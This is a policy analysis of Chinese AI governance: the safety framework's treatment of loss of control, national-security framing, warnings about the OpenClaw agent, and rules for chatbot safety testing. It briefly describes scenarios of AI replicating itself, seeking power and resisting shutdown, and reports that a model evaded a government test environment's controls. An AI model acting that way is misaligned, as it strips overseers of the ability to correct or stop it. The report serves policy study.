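| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Politburo, April 2025; TC260's emergency guidelines, September 2025, as stages of a procedure; Politburo, January 2026, in the *Qiushi* text |
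| Loss of control, or out of control | Framework 1.0, September 2024; Framework 2.0, September 2025; Xinhua's feature and the *Qiushi* text of the Politburo speech, January 2026; Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 |

Some analysts also see a reference to loss of control in the oldest of these phrases. When a 2025 essay on national security called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" technology, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* took the phrase as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. That seems a stretch, because officials had been repeating the slogan since 2018, when the Politburo was mainly discussing industrial growth.

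### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Framework goes much further than the leaders' speeches in describing how people might lose control of AI. Version 1.0, which TC260 released on 9 September 2024, divides risks into "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in models, data and computing systems, and "application" risks, which come from how people use them.

Each class contains 13 risks. They include biased output, data leaks, help for weapon-makers, and foreign export restrictions, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software. TC260 put "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last of the 26, under ethical risks, and gave it a single sentence.

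A table at the end of the document matches every risk with technical countermeasures, but it lists only one for uncontrollable AI. The countermeasure is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety should have efficient emergency controls. These might help if software failed in a power station, but they would do nothing about a model that copied itself inside its developer's laboratory.

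Other parts of version 1.0 bear on the problem, although it does not link them to it specifically. It calls for the authorities to register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. It tells developers to keep the ability to return to an earlier version of a model and to work on alignment, which means getting a model to follow human values and intentions. It also says organisations in sensitive sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to manual methods.

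Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. The preface says AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year, citing models that reason through problems step by step and small, efficient open models that almost anyone can run.

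This version adds a third class of risk, called "derivative" risks, which are the wider effects of AI on society, such as falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but the official text of 1.0 has two.

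AI that breaks free of human control now belongs to the derivative class. The description, which Tsinghua CISS reproduces, is close to the 2024 sentence: AI acquires resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control. The main addition is a possible cause, a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence, which the drafters say they cannot rule out.

Both versions make self-awareness part of the scenario, and it isn't clear why. A system could gather resources, copy itself and resist being switched off without any awareness, so the detail makes the risk sound more remote than it needs to.

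Preventing loss of control also became one of the Framework's governing principles in 2025. The Framework calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and refers to risks to humanity's survival and development. Jiang reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new approach a "major leap" in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website. The commentary's publication there shows that the regulator was happy to publicize this change, though it is weak evidence of the new approach's quality.

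Sheehan and Singer and Tsinghua CISS describe the main measures against loss of control in version 2.0:

- People keep the final decision at critical stages of a system's operation.
- "Circuit breakers" and one-click controls allow people to intervene in extreme situations.
- Developers regularly test whether a model could create a risk of loss of control.
- Monitoring and emergency response keep incidents from happening or spreading.
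- Stricter rules on end use apply where AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

This is much more than the single countermeasure of 2024. The testing requirement is probably the most useful addition, because it could reveal a problem before release. A circuit breaker helps only if the system can't get around it, and a model that has already copied itself to other computers might well be able to. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision works for a hospital or a bank, but it is harder with an agent that takes thousands of small steps on its own.

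TC260 has since examined the safety of agents in more detail in a 90-page report. It identified 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, and proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

Version 2.0 also introduces a way of grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists this among the new version's most significant changes. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A more capable system can therefore receive a higher risk grade before anyone has misused it. The drafters leave each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme.

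### A guide that binds nobody

Neither version is law. The official announcement of version 2.0 calls it a "technical document", and a company can ignore it without breaking any rule. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

They have some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk. However, the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention concern labelling, which is about managing information and does nothing to keep a powerful model under control.

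If TC260 wrote the Framework mainly to impress foreign governments, it would reveal less about what officials in Beijing believe. Both versions came with an official English translation, and the drafters present the project as part of China's diplomacy on AI. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. The Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and version 1.0 most clearly affected Chinese standards. The case is fairly strong, though the Framework could be meant for both audiences.

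That still doesn't make loss of control a high priority. Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the top priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank later accepted that AGI could bring a risk of loss of control, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

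Official interest has continued since the January speeches. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. Two weeks later, the publication covered version 3.0 of the Framework.

### How the International AI Safety Report defines it

The International AI Safety Report has the closest thing to a shared international definition of loss of control. Its first edition, from 2025, defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations worked on the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026).

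The Framework describes AI competing with humanity for control, which is much the same danger as in the international definition. But the international definition doesn't depend on self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence, and it is stricter in two other ways.

One difference is the word "anyone" in the international experts' definition. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a weapon, somebody is in control of the AI, so the experts would class the case as malicious use. Framework 2.0 puts it under *shikong*. A foreign reader who sees "loss of control" in a translated Chinese document could easily mistake a passage about terrorism for one about rogue AI.

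The other is the condition that people have no clear way to regain control. Under Li Qiang's definition in the Tsinghua glossary, a system is out of control whenever it fails to pursue the goals people intended, even if an engineer can fix it quickly. TC260's emergency measures also assume that people can usually recover control. The Chinese term thus covers everything from a faulty car to a threat to human survival.

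Western policymakers have similar trouble with the term. In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research complains that governments have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what loss of control means. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases by degree and proposes managing the risk through three things outside the model: where people deploy it, what resources it can reach and what they authorise it to do. Much of the Chinese Framework works on the same principle, limiting end uses and setting rules for sensitive sectors.

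Tsinghua CISS offers another way to decide whether control has been lost, borrowing from international law on when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI, but he doesn't work through the consequences. A company that gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose its own steps might pass the first test but would often fail the second, even when the agent was doing its job properly.

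## Why does the Party treat AI as a matter of national security?

Xinhua's sidelights report of 24 January goes directly from "technology out of control" to national security. It next says that the rougher the wind and waves, the more carefully officials must coordinate development and security. It then cites Xi's national security doctrine and a remark he made in 2013 about unforeseeable dangers. An official reading the report would have understood that AI belonged under national security, which already had its own doctrine, commission and ministry.

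### Political security comes first

Xi set out the comprehensive national security concept (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's National Security Commission, which he chairs. His original list had eleven fields, including the economy, culture, society, technology and the environment, whereas most governments use "national security" mainly for defence, espionage and terrorism. Recent official lists have about twenty fields, with separate entries for AI and data.

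Xi called political security the foundation of national security. Official texts define it as the security of the regime and the political system, which above all means keeping the Communist Party in power.

The government repeated this ranking in May 2025 in its first white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025). One heading states that political security comes first. The chapter on what security work protects begins with the Party's ruling position and the socialist system, followed by public wellbeing, economic development and territory. "Emerging fields", where AI belongs, are fifth and last. The white paper also calls, in another heading, for the Party's "absolute leadership" over security work. The Diplomat's *China's 2025 National Security White Paper* (2025) took this to mean that the Party would extend its command over many domains.

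Foreign analysts saw some nervousness in the document. Goto Yohei of Japan's defence research institute wrote in a 2025 commentary that it mixed confidence with anxiety and stretched the idea of security very widely. In *Sources of instability*, von Sydow (2025) noted that it was more specific about foreign threats than domestic ones, and sensed a worry that internal stability was under strain. He also pointed out that Chinese white papers are tools of public communication, so this one is better evidence of what the leadership wants people to hear than of what it privately fears.

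Under this doctrine, AI can count as a security matter in its own right or because it affects another field on the list. Fake news about the Party spread on a large scale and a program that breaks into a power grid both qualify. Chinese officials therefore often discuss rumours, spies and AI running out of control in a single document, which can seem confused to a reader who expects "AI safety" to be a separate subject.

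### The 2013 speech

Xi made the 2013 remark at a seminar for new members and alternates of the Central Committee, and *Qiushi* published the speech in 2019. He warned them of unforeseeable dangers and told them to think of danger while times were good. The danger he had in mind was the Party losing power. In the same speech, he asked why the Soviet Union collapsed and gave the fierce struggle over ideology as an important reason.

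Xinhua's reporters seem to use the 2013 quotation to illustrate Xi's recollection of the first seminar after the 2012 congress. But Xi recalled a class for provincial and ministerial leaders, and the 2013 audience was the new Central Committee, so these may have been separate occasions.

Xi may not have connected AI with the doctrine himself. In the *Qiushi* text of the seminar speech, he mentions AI's "latent dangers" in the first of four points on the plan, about changes at home and abroad. He discusses the security doctrine in the fourth, without mentioning AI. Either the reporters put the two subjects together, or they followed a longer version of the speech in which Xi did.

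Either way, the connection was an old one by then.

### How AI entered the security system

When Xi asked the Politburo in October 2018 for work on AI's potential risks, the aim was to protect "the people's interests and national security". People's Daily quoted that line again in June 2026, in an article describing AI as a key variable in national security.

China's top legislators heard a lecture on AI the same year from Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan told them that the major developed countries were using AI to become more competitive and protect their national security (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, translated by DigiChina). He also listed "loss of control over security" among the social problems AI might cause. The Chinese phrase, *anquan shikong* (安全失控),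 contains the word for loss of control that Xinhua and Xi used in 2026. It is the first of five parallel phrases that use the character for "lose", and the others concern law, morals, ethics and privacy. Tan may have chosen the word partly to fit this pattern, so the phrase shouldn't be read as a theory of rogue AI.

The National Security Commission discussed AI on 30 May 2023, at its first meeting after the 2022 Party congress. Xi chaired the meeting, which called for efforts to safeguard political security and improve the security governance of internet data and AI, according to Xinhua's readout. The commission also approved a document on building a national system for security risk monitoring and early warning. Xi's later request for "monitoring, early warning and emergency response" therefore has roots in national security policy as well as in disaster management.

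In February 2025 the revised national emergency plan added AI safety to the hazards that officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan covers every kind of public emergency and mentions AI only briefly. It matters mostly because it makes AI accidents part of the ordinary administrative work of officials who may have no interest in the technology.

A leader who thought it absurd that machines could escape human control could still have approved all of these steps out of concern about hackers and rumours.

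### What the state security minister fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the fullest official list of AI threats on 13 September 2026 in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. Bloomberg described it as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI, in a report that the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried in translation.

In David Cowhig's English translation, Chen opens by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition, and lists innovation as the primary driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". He doesn't treat AI mainly as a danger, but he then discusses six risks, which the financial site JRJ (金融界) summarised in Chinese.

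The first concern is information that could undermine the Party. Chen writes that more than 500 million people were using Chinese AI products by June 2026. He says "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated articles and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and so wage "cognitive war" on China. He calls this a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Foreign media picked up this point in headlines such as Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

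Cyberattacks come second and data theft third. Chen says foreign spy agencies use AI to trawl for state data, trade secrets and personal information, and to build profiles of people. He also blames Chinese users who type sensitive material into foreign AI products.

Chen's fourth risk is dependence on foreign technology. He accuses "certain countries" of using their lead in theory, models and computing power to hold others back through trade blacklists, technology controls, monopolised standards and closed-source software. He objects that they do this in the name of "safeguarding national security". Bloomberg connected the complaint with Xi's speech in July, in which he opposed stretching the idea of national security. The complaint is somewhat inconsistent with the minister's own doctrine, which covers about twenty fields, though Chen would presumably answer that China is defending itself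 and the United States is holding others down.

The same security doctrine supports both caution and speed in AI policy. Officials have a reason to restrict AI products because they fear rumours and leaks, but they also worry about foreign control over chip supplies, which is a reason to build Chinese chips and models as fast as possible. Chen asks for a nationwide mobilisation of resources to do so.

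The fifth risk is to social governance. Chen mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned training data, misuse of personal information and uncertainty over who is responsible when a system decides by itself. He adds that law and ethics keep falling behind. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) put this last point under its headline.

His account of this risk leaves out unemployment, although job losses are an obvious way AI could cause unrest. TC260 lists falling demand for labour among AI's wider social effects, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 tells officials to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation toward work that creates them. Both texts treat job loss as a problem of welfare and social order. Linking it to political security is an inference, though an easy one to make because China counts social stability as part of national security.

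The last risk Chen describes is military. He cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI helped combine intelligence, support decisions and identify targets.

Loss of control isn't one of Chen's six risks. The next day, the Cyberspace Administration released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with "loss of control" as a core risk, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The two lists probably differ because of who wrote them. In five of Chen's six risks, a foreign rival or other hostile party does the harm, as one would expect from the head of a counter-espionage service. A system that slips out of its developer's control has no enemy behind it. His omission is therefore weak evidence that the leadership dismisses the danger, but it does suggest that the ministry with the most secret powers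 is focused on other risks.

### The lobster warnings

Officials faced a more practical test in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and operates the user's computer by itself. Chinese users nicknamed it the "lobster" because of its red logo. Qi (2026) reported in *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* that "raising lobsters" became a craze and that the cities of Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support it.

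National agencies responded with a run of warnings:

- On 5 February the industry ministry said that some installations carried high security risks under default or improper settings, according to Global Times. An account tied to the state secrets administration later urged government agencies to be extremely careful.
- On 10 March the national computer emergency response team called the default security settings "extremely fragile", as China Daily (2026) reported.
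- On 11 March the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists official updates, limited exposure to the internet and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the permissions it needs.
- On 17 March the Ministry of State Security issued a safety manual for users.
- On 22 March the emergency response team and an industry association released guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

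Government bodies and state companies, including the largest banks, also told staff not to install the program on work computers, according to unnamed sources in The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required staff to get approval first.

The state security ministry worried that OpenClaw's wide permissions and ability to act alone would let an attacker take over a device, steal data or manipulate it, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). The manual also covered malicious plugins and poor maintenance. The ministry was mainly concerned with owners losing control of an agent to an attacker, and much less with an agent going wrong on its own.

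Some precautions, such as limiting permissions, reduce the damage an agent can do whether a hacker hijacks it or it misunderstands its task. Security agencies can therefore reduce the risk from badly behaved AI even if they don't believe in that risk, at least for agents on ordinary computers. Limiting permissions helps less against a model capable enough to get around the restrictions.

The warnings weren't a crackdown either. DIGITIMES's *China reins in OpenClaw surge, flags AI agent security risks* said the ministry aimed to cool market hype, and ordinary users could keep using OpenClaw. Security officials issued advice and kept the program off sensitive computers, while cities continued to compete for the industry.

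### Hacking models change the argument

Chen was most alarmed by American models, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He says some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a path of attack and carry out complex break-ins. This reduces the skill and money an attacker needs and endangers the networks that run China's critical infrastructure. Chen expects a phase of "AI versus AI", with both attack and defence fully automated.

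Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. As Martin points out, he also left out China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to search for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Chen was right that people with modest resources can have powerful hacking tools, but China is a source of that danger as well as a target.

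Chinese researchers had warned of the danger months before him. In April 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, joined Yoshua Bengio and other foreign scientists in London. They warned in a joint statement, summarised by the Tsinghua institute (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026), that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. In March, Tsinghua CISS had published a report on terrorists and criminal gangs misusing frontier AI, after discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution and a conflict mediation group. In a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chen Kai, Li Ding, Meng Guozhu and colleagues (2026) argued that stealthy, fast-changing AI attacks and the state's urgent demand for security were altering the roles of government, research institutes and companies.

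A September story by the news agency AFP, which ran in Hürriyet Daily News as *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, claimed that hacking models were changing how Beijing sees AI's dangers. In one example, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a self-spreading program, that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told AFP that jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had all made AI a higher priority for Beijing.

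The change was probably more in urgency than in belief, since TC260 had already listed cyberattacks and help for weapon-makers among AI's risks in 2024. Mythos added a case that a security official could understand without accepting any theory about superintelligence, because the doctrine already covered hackers, foreign companies and vulnerable power stations.

### Does calling it national security help?

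The national security label carries authority because Xi chairs the commission that has taken up AI, and few ministries or local governments can safely ignore a matter it has declared important. Chen wants a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risk, and Caixin's report on his article (财新, 2026) connects this with the five-year plan's programme for modernising national security. Experts who worry about loss of control are more likely to be heard within that programme than outside it.

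Treating AI as a security matter can also bring money. *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (Li, 2026) reports that Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, told a Beijing conference that cybersecurity is a "foundational industry" whose market grows as AI spreads. Qi's company sells cybersecurity products, so he has an interest in saying this. But the engineer Wu Jiangxing made a related argument at a meeting in Chengdu in January 2026, according to Ma Jun in Global Times (环球时报). Wu thinks the AI race is a marathon that will be won by the country that spreads the technology through its economy most efficiently. Power companies, banks and government offices won't adopt AI widely until they know how much harm its errors could do and who would be liable, and regulators can't supervise what they can't measure. On this view, spending on measuring AI risk also supports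 growth, which makes the argument attractive to a government that wants both safety and growth.

Some Chinese experts worry about putting too much emphasis on security. In a September 2026 article that *Qiushi*'s website reposted from Guangming Daily, the law scholar Zou Xuegeng denies that stricter rules automatically make AI safer and looser ones make it dangerous. If officials cared only about security, he writes, even customer-service bots and office assistants would struggle. He prefers the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026 and promises risk monitoring as well as state support for research and computing power.

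Secrecy is another drawback of treating AI as a security matter, and the clearest example so far is American. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which security agencies test the hacking ability of advanced models against a classified benchmark. Officials also reportedly told the government's main AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect. There are good reasons to hide a test from which people could learn how to attack a power grid, but outside scientists can't check a secret result, and other governments have little reason to trust it.

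China could end up in the same position. Asia Society finds that the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the state security ministry, the armed forces and several other bodies all have a stake in frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating it. The bodies with security powers are generally not the ones with the skills to test models. Handing the job to the security services would give evaluations more authority but probably make them less open. Public pressure would do little to correct mistakes. Kevin Xu, who runs a US technology hedge fund, told AFP that China and the United States have similar AI safety problems, but that in China these "don't get litigated or go viral in public".

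The doctrine also puts political security first when officials are short of time or staff, so a model that spreads forbidden opinions is a more pressing case than one that might someday copy itself. Tse explains Beijing's priorities more sympathetically. He says Beijing sees AI as a very useful technology that regulation can manage, much like electricity or the car, and concentrates on harms that people already suffer. That approach is reasonable for deepfakes and fraud. It works less well for a danger that gives little warning, because regulators can learn from many car crashes but may not get many chances to learn from an AI system that nobody can shut down.

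A narrow focus on hacking has a similar weakness. Asia Society argues that a US process built for cyber defence could miss biological weapons and models acting on their own. The same criticism applies to Chen's list.

Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, thinks treating AI as a security matter both helps and hurts international cooperation. He told AFP that China and the United States were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, which made working together more urgent. He also said China was concerned that "security" could be used to restrict its technological development. The same concern appears in Chen's article, which lists both American models and American export controls as threats.

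Hacking is especially awkward for the two governments to discuss because each suspects the other of doing it. Asia Society expects an easier start with risks such as biological and nuclear misuse, where neither side wants dangerous knowledge to reach third parties. It includes loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario. Yet nobody would be using an escaped AI system to spy on or attack a rival, so in that respect loss of control should be easier for rivals to discuss than most of what worries Chen.

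## Which rules and tests stand behind the warning?

Chen's article and the lobster warnings showed companies what worries officials, but written rules determine what companies must do. By January 2026, China had more of these rules for AI than most countries, and they deal mainly with what AI products show to the public. As of early December 2026, no binding Chinese rule appears to require developers to test whether a model could escape human control, or to hold back a model that might.

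To see how the rules fit together, suppose a company in Hangzhou is training a general-purpose chatbot called Lantern and wants to offer it to the Chinese public.

### Before the public can use it

China's main rules on generative AI are interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect that August and cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Lantern's developer therefore has no duties under these measures while the model stays in the laboratory, however capable it becomes.

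This makes sense if the danger is a chatbot that spreads rumours, since Lantern can't mislead the public until the public can use it. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because an AI system could acquire resources and copy itself, as in the scenario TC260's governance framework describes, from inside the developer's own network.

Newer rules on ethics review may cover work in the laboratory. Ten government departments issued them in April 2026 to turn ethical principles into steps that officials can check, according to Duan Zhichao and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work. Certain high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026)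 explains. A committee could ask whether Lantern might deceive its developers or resist correction, but the question might never come up, because the triggers for expert review that Latham & Watkins lists concern effects on people.

The 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have required all of a model's training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models relied on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia. The rule would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to a New York Times story reprinted by The Star. In the final version, officials applied the information controls to what a model produces for the public.

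A milder check on training data has since come back through a technical standard.

### A test of 1,000 questions

To launch Lantern, the company has to assess the chatbot's safety. It would use the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* notes that the standard largely repeats a technical document of February 2024. CSET's title refers to "basic safety requirements", while ChinaTalk calls it a content security standard. "Safety" and "security" are both translations of *anquan*, but ChinaTalk's version describes the standard's contents better.

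The standard names 31 types of risk in five groups: content that offends official political values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The 2024 document classes 29 of its risks as "illegal and unhealthy information", in the translation published by ETO AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Regulators elsewhere would recognise many of them. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* gives biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and breaches of copyright as examples, and contrasts them with the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

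The compliance site Tech Jack Solutions lists most of the numbers that Lantern would have to meet:

| What the assessors check | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
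| Questions Lantern should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions Lantern should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a developer from passing simply by having Lantern refuse every question that touches on politics. The questions in that bank cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and Lantern has to give acceptable answers.

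Lantern could give 100 unacceptable answers in the main test and still pass. That tolerance is reasonable for insults or false advertising, where one bad answer does limited harm and the company can correct the problem later, but it would be far too generous for instructions on growing a dangerous virus. Even the stricter refusal test allows 15 failures in 300.

The bigger gap is that the assessors judge what a chatbot writes, not what an agent does. If Lantern could also operate a computer, it might answer every test question acceptably and still, during a long task, get around a restriction its user had set. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British government test environment. A bank of questions and answers is a poor way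 to discover such behaviour.

The 2024 document did tell providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks. It was more demanding about another kind of *anquan*, the security of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. According to CSET, it added an assessment of this that was not in an October 2023 draft.

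The developer can test Lantern itself or hire an outside assessor. It gives the results to the regulator but doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders usually can't tell how well a model did. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The filing rules suggest that the companies tested many of the others privately, though probably for forbidden content.

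### Filing, labels and launch

Lantern's developer next has to file with the Cyberspace Administration. Part of this is an algorithm filing, in which the company describes how its algorithm works. It has to update the filing when the product changes. The requirement applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", according to Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI rules. It began in March 2022 with systems that recommend videos and news, and in January 2023 regulators extended it to "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates text, voices, images and virtual people.

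Generative AI services go through a further filing, which includes the safety assessment. Asia Society calls the Cyberspace Administration's filing system the primary clearance mechanism for these services. In practice it works much like a licence, because Lantern can't launch legally unless the regulator is satisfied.

The authorities therefore have a way to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. But they designed the process around influence over public opinion, and they look more closely at apps they think have more influence. A popular chatbot with mediocre abilities could easily get more scrutiny than a specialist model that is very good at breaking into computers.

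Lantern's output also needs labels. Since September 2025, providers have had to label much AI-generated content in a way users can see or hear, and to put hidden labels in the file data. The labels help people recognise fakes and help the authorities trace them, but they do not make the model easier to control.

### When the chatbot becomes a companion

A few months after launch, the company adds a mode in which Lantern plays a virtual friend who remembers the user and talks about feelings. This mode falls under the rules on "humanlike interaction", an area where a Chinese regulator did write "loss of control" into a draft regulation.

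The Cyberspace Administration published that draft on 27 December 2025, less than four weeks before the January seminar. Under Article 3, the state would supervise these services according to their type and level of risk, to "prevent abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). This is the same word, *shikong*, but in a regulation about emotional companionship. Here it seems to refer to products that harm their users or that regulators can't manage, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence of official concern about rogue AI.

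Five government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They are narrower than the December draft, which covered products that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final version covers such products only if the emotional interaction is continuous, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. It also expressly excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, according to Latham & Watkins. The rules would therefore exempt Lantern's ordinary mode but not its virtual friend.

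The developer must submit a new safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before it launches the companion mode. It must submit another if new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers training data, the handling of users in crisis, protection for children and the elderly, and complaints.

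Under the rules, Lantern can't act as a virtual partner or family member for anyone under 18. If a user shows signs of dependence, it must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the company must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must not prolong the conversation. The company must also restrict or suspend the service if it discovers a major safety risk.

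That last duty is about as close as the binding rules come to the "circuit breakers" in TC260's framework. It could help if Lantern began manipulating its users on a large scale. But it applies to a service the company hosts. It wouldn't help much if the company had released Lantern's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because people could run their own copies.

### Who enforces the rules?

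The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices handle most of the oversight, and the police, the industry ministry, the planning agency and the market regulator take part in particular cases. App stores must also check that a companion app's assessment and filing are complete before listing it.

The fines in the companion rules are small. Regulators can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for a violation that endangers life or health and does real harm. These amounts apply where other laws set no penalty, and China's cybersecurity and data laws allow larger fines. For a big company, the more serious threat is an order to stop signing up users or close the service.

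Publicly known enforcement has mostly targeted content and missing paperwork. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Its targets included face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels. No company seems to have been publicly penalized for a model that was too capable or too hard to control, which is unsurprising because the binding rules set no limit on either.

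| Instrument | In force from | Legal status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | March 2022 | Binding | Influence on opinion, unfair treatment of users |
| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Binding | Fake or misleading content |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Binding | Content offered to the public, data |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Recognising and tracing AI content |
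| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Recommended, but important for filing | 31 risks, mostly in content |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Law, with general tasks for the state | Support for AI, ethics, risk monitoring |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding, on a trial basis | Ethical risks of AI projects |
| Agent guidelines | May 2026 | Guidelines | Improper behaviour by agents |
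| Companion rules | July 2026 | Binding | Dependence, children, users in crisis |

The national standard, GB/T 45654, is a "recommended standard" and so not legally binding, according to ChinaTalk. Tech Jack Solutions says such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators refer to them in enforcement. A developer could in theory ignore the standard's numbers and persuade the regulator in some other way that its chatbot was safe, but few would risk it.

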